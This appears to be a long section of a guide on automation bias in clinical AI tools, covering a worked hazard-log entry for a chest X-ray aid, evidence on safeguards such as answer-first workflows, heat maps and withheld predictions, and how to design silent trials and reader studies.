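In this formula, t is the AI's specificity, c is the share of healthy patients whom doctors correctly clear when the AI marks nothing, and d is the share they clear when it makes a false mark.

If unaided doctors have a specificity of 95%, they raise 490 false alarms among the example's 9,800 healthy patients. An AI with a specificity of 90% wrongly marks 980 of these patients and leaves 8,820 unmarked. If doctors correctly clear 97% of the unmarked patients (c = 0.97), they raise about 265 false alarms among them. Rejecting 80% of the AI's false marks adds another 196, for a total of about 461, which is fewer than the doctors raise unaided. If they reject only 60%, the total rises to about 657.

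The break-even specificity is (v − d) / (c − d), where v is the doctors' unaided specificity. With d = 0.60, this is about 0.95. The tool's specificity is below that, although its sensitivity of 0.90 is well above 0.77. With b = 0.30 as well, the department would find 17 more patients but have about 167 more false alarms, roughly ten for each extra patient. That could be a good exchange if a false alarm leads to a second look at the film, but not if it often leads to a chest drain.

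### A completed hazard-log entry

The hazard log is the running record of identified hazards, their risk ratings, their controls and who is responsible for each. UK rules require one for much health software. One NHS example is a spreadsheet that records each hazard's description, potential clinical impact, possible causes, existing controls, rating of likelihood and consequence, and proposed mitigations.

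According to NHS guidance, the column for existing controls covers measures that are in place now and will remain in place after the software goes live. But *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2025), by Safehand, a consultancy that trains people to use these standards, reports that organisations interpret the term very differently. Safehand counts normal clinical practice, professional training and the limits of the product's intended use as existing controls. It treats everything else as an additional control, which lowers only the residual risk (the risk that remains after controls).

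This convention can mislead a team assessing an AI aid. Doctors read every film before the tool arrives, so their reading looks like an existing control that will remain as effective as before. Once they can see the tool's output, however, they may catch far fewer of the cases it misses. The initial rating should therefore use b, the detection rate with the tool, instead of the rate from before it arrived.

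ISO 14971 defines risk by the probability of harm, so the team's entry also needs an estimate of what happens to patients after a miss. With b = 0.30, doctors would overlook 14 of the 20 pneumothoraces that the AI missed, or about one a month. Most of these patients might come to no serious harm, because a radiologist reads the film in the morning or the lung heals.

All details below are invented. The hospital scores likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. A likelihood of 3 means about once a year, 2 means about once every two to five years, and a consequence of 4 means a life-threatening injury.

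| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard number and name | CXR-07: Pneumothorax overlooked on an unmarked film |
| Description | The software marks nothing on a film that shows a pneumothorax. The night doctor accepts the film as normal and sends the patient home. |
| Potential clinical impact | The lung collapses further outside the hospital. The patient may need emergency treatment and could die. |
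| Possible causes | The software misses small pneumothoraces. The doctor takes the absence of marks as reassurance. Doctors are tired, interrupted or short of time. The output appears with the film. |
| Existing controls | Doctors read every film, with an assumed detection rate of 30% when the software misses a pneumothorax. A radiologist reports films after 8 a.m. |
| Estimate | 14 overlooked cases in 400 nights. Half of these patients leave before the radiologist's report, and one in seven of those becomes seriously ill, which gives about one serious injury in 13 months. |
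| Initial risk rating | Likelihood 3 × consequence 4 = 12 |
| Proposed mitigations | Design: the output stays hidden until the doctor records a reading. Workflow: the specialist reviews the film before any patient with unexplained breathlessness goes home, and the radiologist reads discharged patients' films first. Training: residents practise on films that the software got wrong. |
| Residual risk rating | Likelihood 2 × consequence 4 = 8. This is provisional. It assumes that the mitigations raise the detection rate from 30% to 60%, which would leave eight overlooked cases and about one serious injury every two years. |
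| Evidence needed | A test in which residents read films that the software has missed, under night-shift conditions. |
| Comparison without the tool | Doctors alone would miss about 40 of the 200 pneumothoraces. With the tool and no new mitigations, they would miss about 23, including the 14 in this entry. |
| Responsible person | Lead consultant for emergency medicine |
| Status and next review | Open. The team will review it after the test, after any software update and after any missed pneumothorax. |

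## Choosing safeguards in the display, the workflow and training

The hazard log for the chest X-ray aid includes a proposal to hide the software's output until the doctor has recorded a reading. Together with two other measures, this is assumed to double doctors' detection rate on films where the software misses an abnormality, from 30% to 60%. A hospital needs evidence for that figure. Researchers have tested several such safeguards, mostly on written cases, and those that reduced errors usually had drawbacks, such as lost time or clinicians ignoring good advice.

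### Whether the clinician or the AI goes first

A clinician who commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's output can weigh that output against their own opinion. The dermatologists in Küper's study worked in this order, and after wrong advice they gave up only 14% of their correct answers. If the residents in the X-ray example behaved the same way, and would have found 80% of the pneumothoraces the AI missed without its help, they would detect about 69% of them. If those films are also hard for people, and the residents would have found only 50% unaided, they would detect about 43%. The 60% in the log therefore depends on how difficult the missed films are as well as on the safeguard.

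This order also leads people to stick to their own mistakes. The same dermatologists corrected only 10% of their wrong answers after seeing correct advice.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared consulting an AI before and after answering. It gave 70 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group could use the AI from the start. The other group answered with conventional resources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. It gave its own opinion and summarised where this matched theirs and where it differed, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

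Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI. The three-point difference between the final scores could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

The AI in this trial scored close to 90% alone, and the researchers planted no errors in its advice. When advice is that accurate, the physicians who rely on it most will usually do best, so the result is only a limited argument for showing the AI's answer early. The trial is much more informative about what a hospital loses by making doctors answer first when the advice is right than about what it gains when the advice is wrong.

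The physicians' answers also seem to have influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed it to analyse each case before considering the physician's view, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A second opinion that echoes the first can reassure a doctor without providing an independent check. Software that analyses an X-ray before the doctor enters any text avoids this problem, and a language-model tool could do the same by analysing the case before it receives the doctor's answer.

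Other evidence is just as mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other in sequence. Not all hand-offs require the clinician to commit to an answer, however. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians rarely changed a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's suggestions. Those with AI included the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for those without it. GPT-5 alone did so in 77.1% of cases, so the clinicians left many of its correct suggestions unused.

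The choice should depend on which error the hospital most wants to prevent. In the X-ray example, the error is a resident glancing at an unmarked film and sending the patient home. Requiring residents to record their own reading before they see the AI's output is meant to prevent that. The same rule could do more harm than good if the tool is far more accurate than its users and its mistakes are easy to reverse. Patients may also prefer that physicians assess them before consulting the AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* found that people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared when the physician looked at its output only after making an independent assessment.

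### Prompts that force reflection

Making the clinician answer before seeing the AI's advice is a cognitive forcing function, an intervention at the moment of decision that interrupts a mental shortcut and makes the person think the problem through. Clinicians used checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose long before AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice in an often-cited experiment.

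They recruited 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI, which was sometimes wrong, suggested replacements and gave reasons. The researchers tested three ways of making people think:

- Participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.
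- They chose an answer unaided, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- They waited 30 seconds, while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

Participants in the forcing-function groups relied less on wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, but they still relied on some in cases where they would have done better without the AI. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. On average, the benefit was larger for people with a high "need for cognition", who like effortful thinking, so forcing functions may be least effective for the users who most need them.

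Supporters of enforced friction can point to that experiment and to medical studies, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, in which forcing functions improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. This makes sense if people skip checks to save effort, because a pause or a required answer reduces the effort they save.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that the forcing functions in the nutrition experiment also made people rely less on the AI when it was right. Forcing functions may also fail to reduce overreliance in clinical decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing interventions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The interventions did particularly badly with participants low in need for cognition.

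*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) makes the more basic criticism that, although forcing functions delay the machine's recommendation, the accompanying explanations still justify only that recommendation. If the software suggests pneumonia, a doctor weighing pneumonia against heart failure gets only the case for pneumonia, even after a thirty-second delay. The paper argues for designing decision support around how people actually make decisions, with the user's own hypotheses at the centre.

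These safeguards also take time. A 30-second wait on each of the 25 films in the X-ray example would add 12.5 minutes to a night shift, much of it while patients queue. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, answering first added 57 seconds per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six participants who had not followed the procedure. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that too much disruption can raise mental load and reduce performance.

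Those six participants also show how people might work around a safeguard. All six were in the 43-member group that had to answer first, and some pasted in the case without their answers, even with a facilitator present in a one-hour session. In a busy department, the obvious workaround is to enter "normal" for every film to unlock the output. The hospital would then have a record of independent readings that nobody had made, which would look like evidence that the safeguard worked.

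On balance, friction is worth using where a wrong decision is hard to undo. The X-ray department could require a recorded reading before any breathless patient goes home and leave it optional for those staying in. This would take less time than requiring one for every patient, and staff would have less reason to get round it. This is a judgement based on the experiments above, none of which tested selective friction in a hospital.

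### Explanations and heat maps

An explanation is supposed to let the user see why the software reached its conclusion and reject it if the reason is bad. Regulators have encouraged manufacturers to supply explanations for this purpose. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, like the one the radiographers saw in Rainey's study.

Jabbour and colleagues tested the idea in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. In the trial, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure (a sudden inability to breathe well enough). Each description included the patient's history, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the participants judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease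 (COPD). A patient could have more than one.

Each clinician judged two patients without AI and then six with it. The AI was a standard model for three of the six and a systematically biased model for the other three, such as one that over-diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, and the rest also saw heat maps.

| What the clinician saw | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0%, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
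|---|---|
| Standard AI, no explanation | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard AI with heat map | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased AI, no explanation | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased AI with heat map | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Heat maps reduced the harm from biased advice by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have had no effect. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which should have given them a good chance of helping. But to use that clue, a doctor had to notice that the colour lay over bone, work out that the model was responding to age, and conclude that its assessment of the lungs was worthless, which is probably harder than reading the X-ray.

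The trial is stronger than many of the experiments described earlier because it measured what the same clinicians did without AI. It shows a large loss of accuracy compared with having no tool. If clinicians always responded in this way, a tool without heat maps would lower average accuracy once about 20% of patients fell into groups for which it was biased. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33%. That difference is weak grounds for choosing heat maps because it comes from two small improvements that could both be chance.

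Other imaging studies support this. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map, but the further gain was not statistically significant. Another of the eight found that participants understood and trusted one type of explanation more than the others, but greater trust does not help when the tool is wrong, and the participants were not clinicians.

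#### Do explanations catch errors or sell them?

Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely evaluate each explanation and instead treat its presence as a general sign that the AI is competent. An explanation could therefore do harm by making wrong advice more persuasive, and *AI Watchdog* cites research in which this happened.

Explanations may still help, because researchers have often tested ones that are hard to use. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This fits the cost-benefit view in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which people decide, more or less consciously, whether checking is worth the effort. On this view, a heat map fails because it leaves the hard part of the check to the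 doctor.

Written reasoning might do better, since a doctor can compare each step with the patient's record. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's real mistakes in the advice.

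Radiologists who received a model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). A list of five possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

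Their figures on wrong advice do not really support that conclusion. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain format. If the reasoning had exposed errors, the first figure should have been noticeably lower. Part of the benefit seems to have come from more accurate advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it did not. Radiologists were also somewhat more willing to follow correct diagnoses that came with reasoning. The advantage of step-by-step reasoning remained after a statistical adjustment for the accuracy of the advice, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong.

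The result for the list of five alternatives is more worrying, because offering such a list resembles good clinical practice. When the model's top diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists still gave that diagnosis in 80.0% of cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the list seems complete, so doctors stop looking for diagnoses that aren't on it. Some of the agreement may have another cause. Radiologists who independently reached the same wrong answer also counted as following the advice, and GPT-4 was wrong on different cases in different formats.

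Many favourable studies cannot settle the dispute. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that simply persuaded everyone to agree with the AI would have looked like a success.

An explanation of the AI's advice may make the tool easier to use, but a hospital should list it in the hazard log as a control on wrong advice only if a test with wrong advice has shown that it works. The most promising explanations point to something the doctor can verify in seconds, such as the laboratory value behind an alert.

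### Displayed confidence

A confidence figure is meant to help clinicians decide when to check more carefully. This works only if the figure is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 90% of the results shown with 90% confidence are right.

Calibration across all patients is not enough, because a biased model can show its highest confidence for the patients it misjudges. Suppose the software gives 1,000 results with 90% confidence and 100 of them are wrong, as that score implies. If all 100 errors are among the results for 200 patients aged over 80, half of that group's results are wrong, but the screen still shows 90%.

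Clinicians may also not respond to an AI's low confidence as intended. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, about a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them on one standard measure, yet giving them its output did not improve their average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight. They benefited most when they were unsure and the AI was confident. When the AI was uncertain, its output made their performance worse, apparently because it confused readings that would otherwise have been fine rather than prompting a careful second look.

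In the nutrition experiment, forcing functions reduced over-reliance more than simple displays did, including one that showed a confidence percentage whenever the AI was unsure. Leroy and colleagues plan to add certainty cues to their autism software because clinicians' confidence did not rise and fall with the software's accuracy. They will need to find out whether the cues fix this mismatch.

### Withholding outputs that are likely to be wrong

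If uncertain advice does harm, the software could withhold it and leave those cases to the clinician, an approach called selective prediction. Researchers have usually evaluated this in computer simulations, using a doctor's unaided answer for every case where the AI's result is withheld. They assume that a doctor who knows a result was withheld behaves like a doctor who has no AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. As in the *JAMA* trial, the AI gave separate predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. This time the clinicians also chose treatments. Each clinician worked on three cases alone and then six with AI. In three of those six, at least one prediction was eligible to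 be withheld.

The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every prediction and 134 to see a version that replaced the suspect ones with a message that the model "defers to you". The second group had to confirm they understood that the hidden prediction could be positive or negative and that they should make their own assessment.

| Decisions for which the AI's prediction was suspect | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given (false positives) | Needed treatments omitted (false negatives) |
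|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI with every prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| AI with suspect predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatment back to almost exactly the unaided level, but it did not reduce omitted treatment, which stayed 11 points higher than when clinicians worked alone. Omitting a treatment may be the more dangerous mistake in acute respiratory failure, for example if a patient with pneumonia gets no antibiotics.

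The paper's title describes this as an increase in false negatives, which is accurate when the comparison is with having no AI. A hospital would therefore be wrong to assume that the tool is harmless when it withholds a prediction. But for a hospital that already shows every prediction, withholding some would be an improvement, because its clinicians would omit about as many treatments as before (42% against 41%) and give fewer unneeded ones.

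Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Alternatively, the predictions still on screen may have drawn their attention away from the withheld condition. Tiredness or haste late in the survey could also account for some of the rise in omitted treatments, since everyone did the unaided cases first and the rise was almost the same in both AI groups.

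The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, which strongly favoured the safeguard. The software hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A real product has to use its own uncertainty to decide what to hide, so it will miss confident mistakes and hide a good deal of correct advice. The false-positive rate would probably not recover as completely in real use.

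The harm may also depend on who uses the tool. When the AI deferred, omitted treatments rose 2 points above the unaided level among clinicians who had used decision support before and 13 points among those who had not. The researchers did not test this difference statistically, and the experienced group was older and included a larger share of physicians, so experience may not be the reason.

Rajpurkar has proposed a more ambitious arrangement, in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about, and clinicians read the rest and see the AI's help only when they are unsure. The last condition is the weak point, because doctors in the Turkish pneumothorax survey were often sure of their wrong answers and would have gone without help when they most needed it.

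The X-ray aid's wording must clearly distinguish films the software has not assessed from films on which it found nothing. Even an explicit message such as "not assessed: read the whole film" needs testing, since clinicians in the experiment had ticked a box to say that they understood the message they were given.

### Behavioural nudges

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one on 72 physicians who already had training in AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, preprint, June 2026). Each physician assessed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

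The safeguard combined a statement of ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, to set expectations, with a warning specific to each case. For the warning, three language models from different families rated the recommendation, and the physician saw the average of their ratings as a number and a red, amber or green light. A control group saw only the recommendations.

Physicians who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the nudge made no difference on the three cases with sound advice, the gain on the three with wrong advice would be about 15 points. The nudge is one of the few safeguards supported by randomised evidence from doctors given wrong advice, although the confidence interval includes a trivial benefit.

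The traffic light, based on three other models, gave the physicians new information about whether the advice was right. That is closer to a second opinion than to a change of presentation, so "nudge" understates it. Because the physicians received the traffic light and the accuracy statement together, the trial cannot show whether the accuracy statement contributed anything.

The errors used to test the traffic light may also have been easier to catch than those it would face in practice. People inserted them, so the other models had a fair chance of detecting them. When a language model makes a mistake of its own, others trained on similar text may make it too, and the light would then be green. A green light on wrong advice could be worse than no light, and a red light on good advice would lead doctors to underuse the tool. Before buying such a checker, a hospital should ask how often it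 catches the mistakes the tool actually makes.

### Training

Training could help by teaching staff that the tool makes mistakes and what those mistakes look like. Many clinicians don't know even the first of these. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the participants in the *JAMA* trial were unaware that AI models could be systematically biased.

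General knowledge doesn't seem to be enough, because planted errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan after 20 hours of AI training. The nudge improved the scores of physicians who had also been trained in AI, which suggests that training had left room for improvement. Neither trial had an untrained group, so neither can show how much the training helped.

Clinical training may matter more than AI training. In the autism study, clinicians who had finished their medical training coped better with wrong advice than those who had not, though this finding rests on very few decisions. A doctor who knows what a small pneumothorax looks like can reject a wrong result without knowing how the software works. This supports including unaided film reading in the residents' session and using films that this product got wrong, so that residents learn where to look when the software marks nothing.

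That kind of practice is inexpensive and could plausibly help, but it is the least tested of the three mitigations in the hazard log. Its benefits will also diminish as residents rotate and temporary staff arrive. A session could even make people check less if it reassures them that they now know the tool's weaknesses.

### Matching the safeguard to the error

| Safeguard | Error it addresses | Strength of evidence | Side effect |
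|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI | Commission and omission errors | Moderate. Clinicians who answered first seldom gave up correct answers, but the direct comparison of the two orders planted no errors and found no overall difference. | Clinicians keep more of their own mistakes. It takes time and invites token answers. |
| Enforced pause, or output only on request | Mainly commission errors | Moderate for lay people, weak for clinical decisions. Forcing interventions failed in an experiment on psychiatric risk. | Frustration, delay and less use of correct advice |
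| Heat maps | Commission errors | Fairly good evidence of little or no protection, including a randomised trial with 457 clinicians | They may reassure without informing. |
| Written reasoning | Commission errors | Mixed. Accuracy rose in one randomised trial, but radiologists followed wrong advice as often as without the reasoning. | Wrong advice may become more persuasive, and a list of alternatives may narrow the search. |
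| Displayed confidence | Commission errors and disuse | Weak | Confident mistakes become more convincing, and uncertain outputs can distract. |
| Withholding outputs likely to be wrong | Mainly commission errors | Moderate. One randomised experiment, with unrealistically good selection of what to withhold. | Clinicians omit more needed treatments than they would with no AI. |
| Accuracy statement with a case-by-case traffic light | Commission errors | Promising. One randomised trial, so far a preprint. | A wrong colour can endorse bad advice or discredit good advice. |
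| General AI training | Commission and omission errors | Weak. Trained doctors still followed wrong advice, and the trials had no untrained group. | Staff time, and possibly false confidence |
| Practice on the product's own mistakes | Mainly omission errors, if it includes unmarked films | Very weak. Plausible but largely untested. | The hospital must repeat it for new staff and after software updates. |

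## Testing clinicians and the tool together before it goes live

The hospital in the X-ray example can check the 60% detection rate assumed in its hazard log before any patient depends on the tool. It can show residents films that the software got wrong and record what they decide.

### The order of the tests

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places silent running after tests on stored data and before studies of how clinicians use the tool. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting a pilot only once the tool has met the criteria for success in earlier tests. For a hospital buying a finished product, the sequence might look like this:

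| Test | Who sees the output | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone test on stored films | The project team | Sensitivity and specificity on the hospital's own films, including those with small pneumothoraces | How doctors respond to the output |
| Silent running | The project team | Failures on live data, such as missing files, late results and unsuitable films | How doctors respond to the output |
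| Formative usability tests | A handful of intended users | Misunderstandings of the display | How often users make each error |
| Simulation or reader study | A representative group of users | How users act on right and wrong advice | Behaviour with real patients over months |
| Supervised pilot | A few trained users, with a second reader | Workarounds, delays and use outside the tool's purpose | The rate of rare errors |

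### Silent running

During silent running, the tool processes live patient data, but no clinician sees the results. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month run at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. A model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the researchers tracked its accuracy month by month.

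Live data include things a stored test set may lack. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* mentions the hospital's true mix of cases and the variation in how staff take images. In the X-ray example, running the software silently could show how often it analyses a portable film as if it were a standard one.

A trial in which clinicians don't see the tool's output cannot detect automation bias, because they have no advice to follow. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* explains that an NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software was run this way partly to remove that risk. A good result from such a trial is therefore evidence about the software alone. It provides a value for s in the hazard analysis's team-sensitivity formula, but not for a or b.

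Even the evidence about the software may be limited. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found that researchers overwhelmingly reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians found in patients. There are no formal guidelines for these trials, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

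Checking the outputs also requires a reliable diagnosis to compare them with. In *The silent trial*, researchers testing a model for obstructive hydronephrosis (a kidney swollen because urine cannot drain) counted patients as having the condition if they had surgery. The researchers acknowledged that surgery also depends on the patient's preferences and the surgeon's judgement. For the X-ray aid, the hospital could use a later CT scan where one exists and a panel of radiologists for the other films.

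During silent running, doctors still read every film unaided, so the hospital can also count how many of the software's misses they catch. This would show whether those films are also hard for people, which made a large difference to the estimated harm in the hazard analysis. But at the rates assumed in that analysis, three months would produce about 45 pneumothoraces and only four or five misses. Running the software on films from previous years would be a quicker way to collect more.

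### Usability tests and simulations

In a formative usability test, an observer watches a few intended users work with the display while the team can still change it. The observer might ask a resident what a score of 30 means, or what they would do next if the screen showed "not assessed".

Six participants are enough to expose common misunderstandings but not rare ones. If one user in four misreads the score, the chance that at least one of the six will misread it is 82%. If only one user in 20 misreads it, the chance is 26%. The observer should also watch what participants do after they explain the display correctly. In the experiment on withheld predictions, clinicians confirmed that they understood the message and still omitted more treatments than they did without AI.

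A simulation also recreates the work that surrounds reading a film. For example, an actor plays a breathless patient, the phone rings, and the resident has to decide whether to send the patient home. This can expose errors that a reader study would miss, such as failing to return to a film after an interruption. However, each scenario takes a long time to run, so a simulation rarely includes enough cases to estimate how often users follow wrong advice. A reader study is better suited to that.

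### Designing the reader study

In a reader study, clinicians judge the same cases with and without the tool. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tested three professors, five senior residents and five junior residents at a hospital in Seoul. The clinicians judged whether each of 100 eardrum images showed chronic otitis media (which the study defined as a visible hole in the eardrum), fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they judged the images again, this time with the AI's diagnosis.

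The study's results are useful, but a hospital might make different choices in its own test. All 13 readers were ear, nose and throat doctors, so the results do not show how a family doctor would respond to the AI, even though non-specialists often diagnose ear disease. For the X-ray aid, the readers should be residents from the night rota who have had the training the hospital plans to give all users.

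Yi and colleagues allowed one minute per image to simulate clinical pressure. The limit created little pressure, because the median reading took three seconds and readers reached the limit in only three of the AI-assisted readings. The X-ray department could simulate its real workload more closely by holding sessions late in a shift, interrupting readers every few minutes and showing them a queue of waiting patients.

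All the readers in Seoul worked unaided first and with AI three months later, so some of their improvement may come from the extra experience, especially among the residents. A hospital can avoid this problem by splitting the films into two sets. In the first session, half of the residents use the tool for set A and read set B unaided, while the other half do the opposite. Several weeks later, the two groups swap which set they read with the tool.

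During testing, the display should work as it will in the department. Asking residents for an answer before they see the output makes it easy to count how often they change their minds, but it also guards against over-reliance. A study that does this will probably underestimate over-reliance if the finished product shows the output immediately.

The test set also needs enough wrong advice of both kinds, false marks and missed abnormalities. The AI in Seoul was wrong about the main diagnosis in only five of the 100 images. Ideally, the wrong cases should be the product's own mistakes instead of planted ones. A possible set for the X-ray aid, with the hospital's expected numbers from the hazard analysis for comparison, might be:

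| Film and output | Films in the test set | Films in 10,000 at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, correctly marked | 30 | 180 |
| Pneumothorax, unmarked | 10 | 20 |
| No pneumothorax, falsely marked | 10 | 980 |
| No pneumothorax, unmarked | 70 | 8,820 |
| Total | 120 | 10,000 |

The software misses a pneumothorax in one of every 12 films in the test set, but in only one of every 500 at the hospital. Frequent errors can make readers more cautious, so the tool could look safer in the study than it is. Disease is also far more common in the test set than in the films the department sees. Average accuracy across the 120 test films would therefore not predict accuracy on the ward, so the hospital should calculate a separate rate for each row and apply those rates to its own mix of films.

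### Counting responses to right and wrong advice

Four measures, each with its own denominator, describe most of what a hospital needs to know.

| Measure | What to count | Divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | Final answers that agree with wrong advice | All cases with wrong advice |
| Correct advice rejected | Final answers that disagree with correct advice | All cases with correct advice |
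| Right-to-wrong switches | Correct unaided answers that become wrong with the tool | Cases with a correct unaided answer and wrong advice |
| Wrong-to-right switches | Wrong unaided answers that become correct with the tool | Cases with a wrong unaided answer and correct advice |

If the software marks nothing on a film with a pneumothorax, a resident who calls the film normal has followed wrong advice. Some residents would have missed the pneumothorax anyway, so the harm from the tool is the miss rate with the tool minus the unaided miss rate on the same films. The first two measures also supply a and b for the team-sensitivity formula.

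The Seoul study produced 1,300 assessments. Clinicians corrected 384 initial errors when they had AI support, but 46 initially correct diagnoses became wrong.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without and with AI | 78.7% and 89.7% | 65.0% and 93.8% | 54.4% and 86.6% |
| Wrong-to-right switches | 48 of 300 assessments | 155 of 500 | 181 of 500 |
| Right-to-wrong switches | 15 of 300 assessments | 11 of 500 | 20 of 500 |
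| Accepted AI advice that differed from their first diagnosis | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct after rejecting such advice | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |

In 33 of the 46 diagnoses that clinicians changed from correct to wrong, the AI had agreed with their first answer, so wrong advice cannot explain those errors. Yi and colleagues attribute them to the ordinary variation between two readings by the same person. If they had not checked whether the AI agreed, they would have blamed automation bias for all 46 errors, when it could have caused at most 13. A hospital can measure this variation by having residents read a few films twice without the tool.

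The acceptance rates do not measure over-reliance either, because most of the advice was right. A better estimate comes from the cases where wrong advice contradicted the clinician's first diagnosis. Clinicians followed the advice in 16 of these cases, and in another 33 they rejected it and gave the correct diagnosis. The published counts imply that in a few more they rejected it but were still wrong, so they followed about 30% of this advice. Only five images had wrong advice, so this figure is rough. The tool raised accuracy by 11 to 32 points even though clinicians followed this much of the wrong advice that contradicted them.

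Professors accepted the least advice, but they were wrong more than half the time when they rejected it, and their accuracy with AI was four points lower than the senior residents'. The hospital should therefore calculate acceptance rates separately for correct and incorrect advice.

### Recording what people do, including the final decision

A questionnaire about trust is much cheaper than a reader study, but its results can be misleading. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, even though they rated them about 0.8 points lower than correct ones on a seven-point scale, after statistical adjustment. An exploratory analysis suggested that the ratings distinguished less well between right and wrong advice on cases participants found difficult, where a warning would be most useful.

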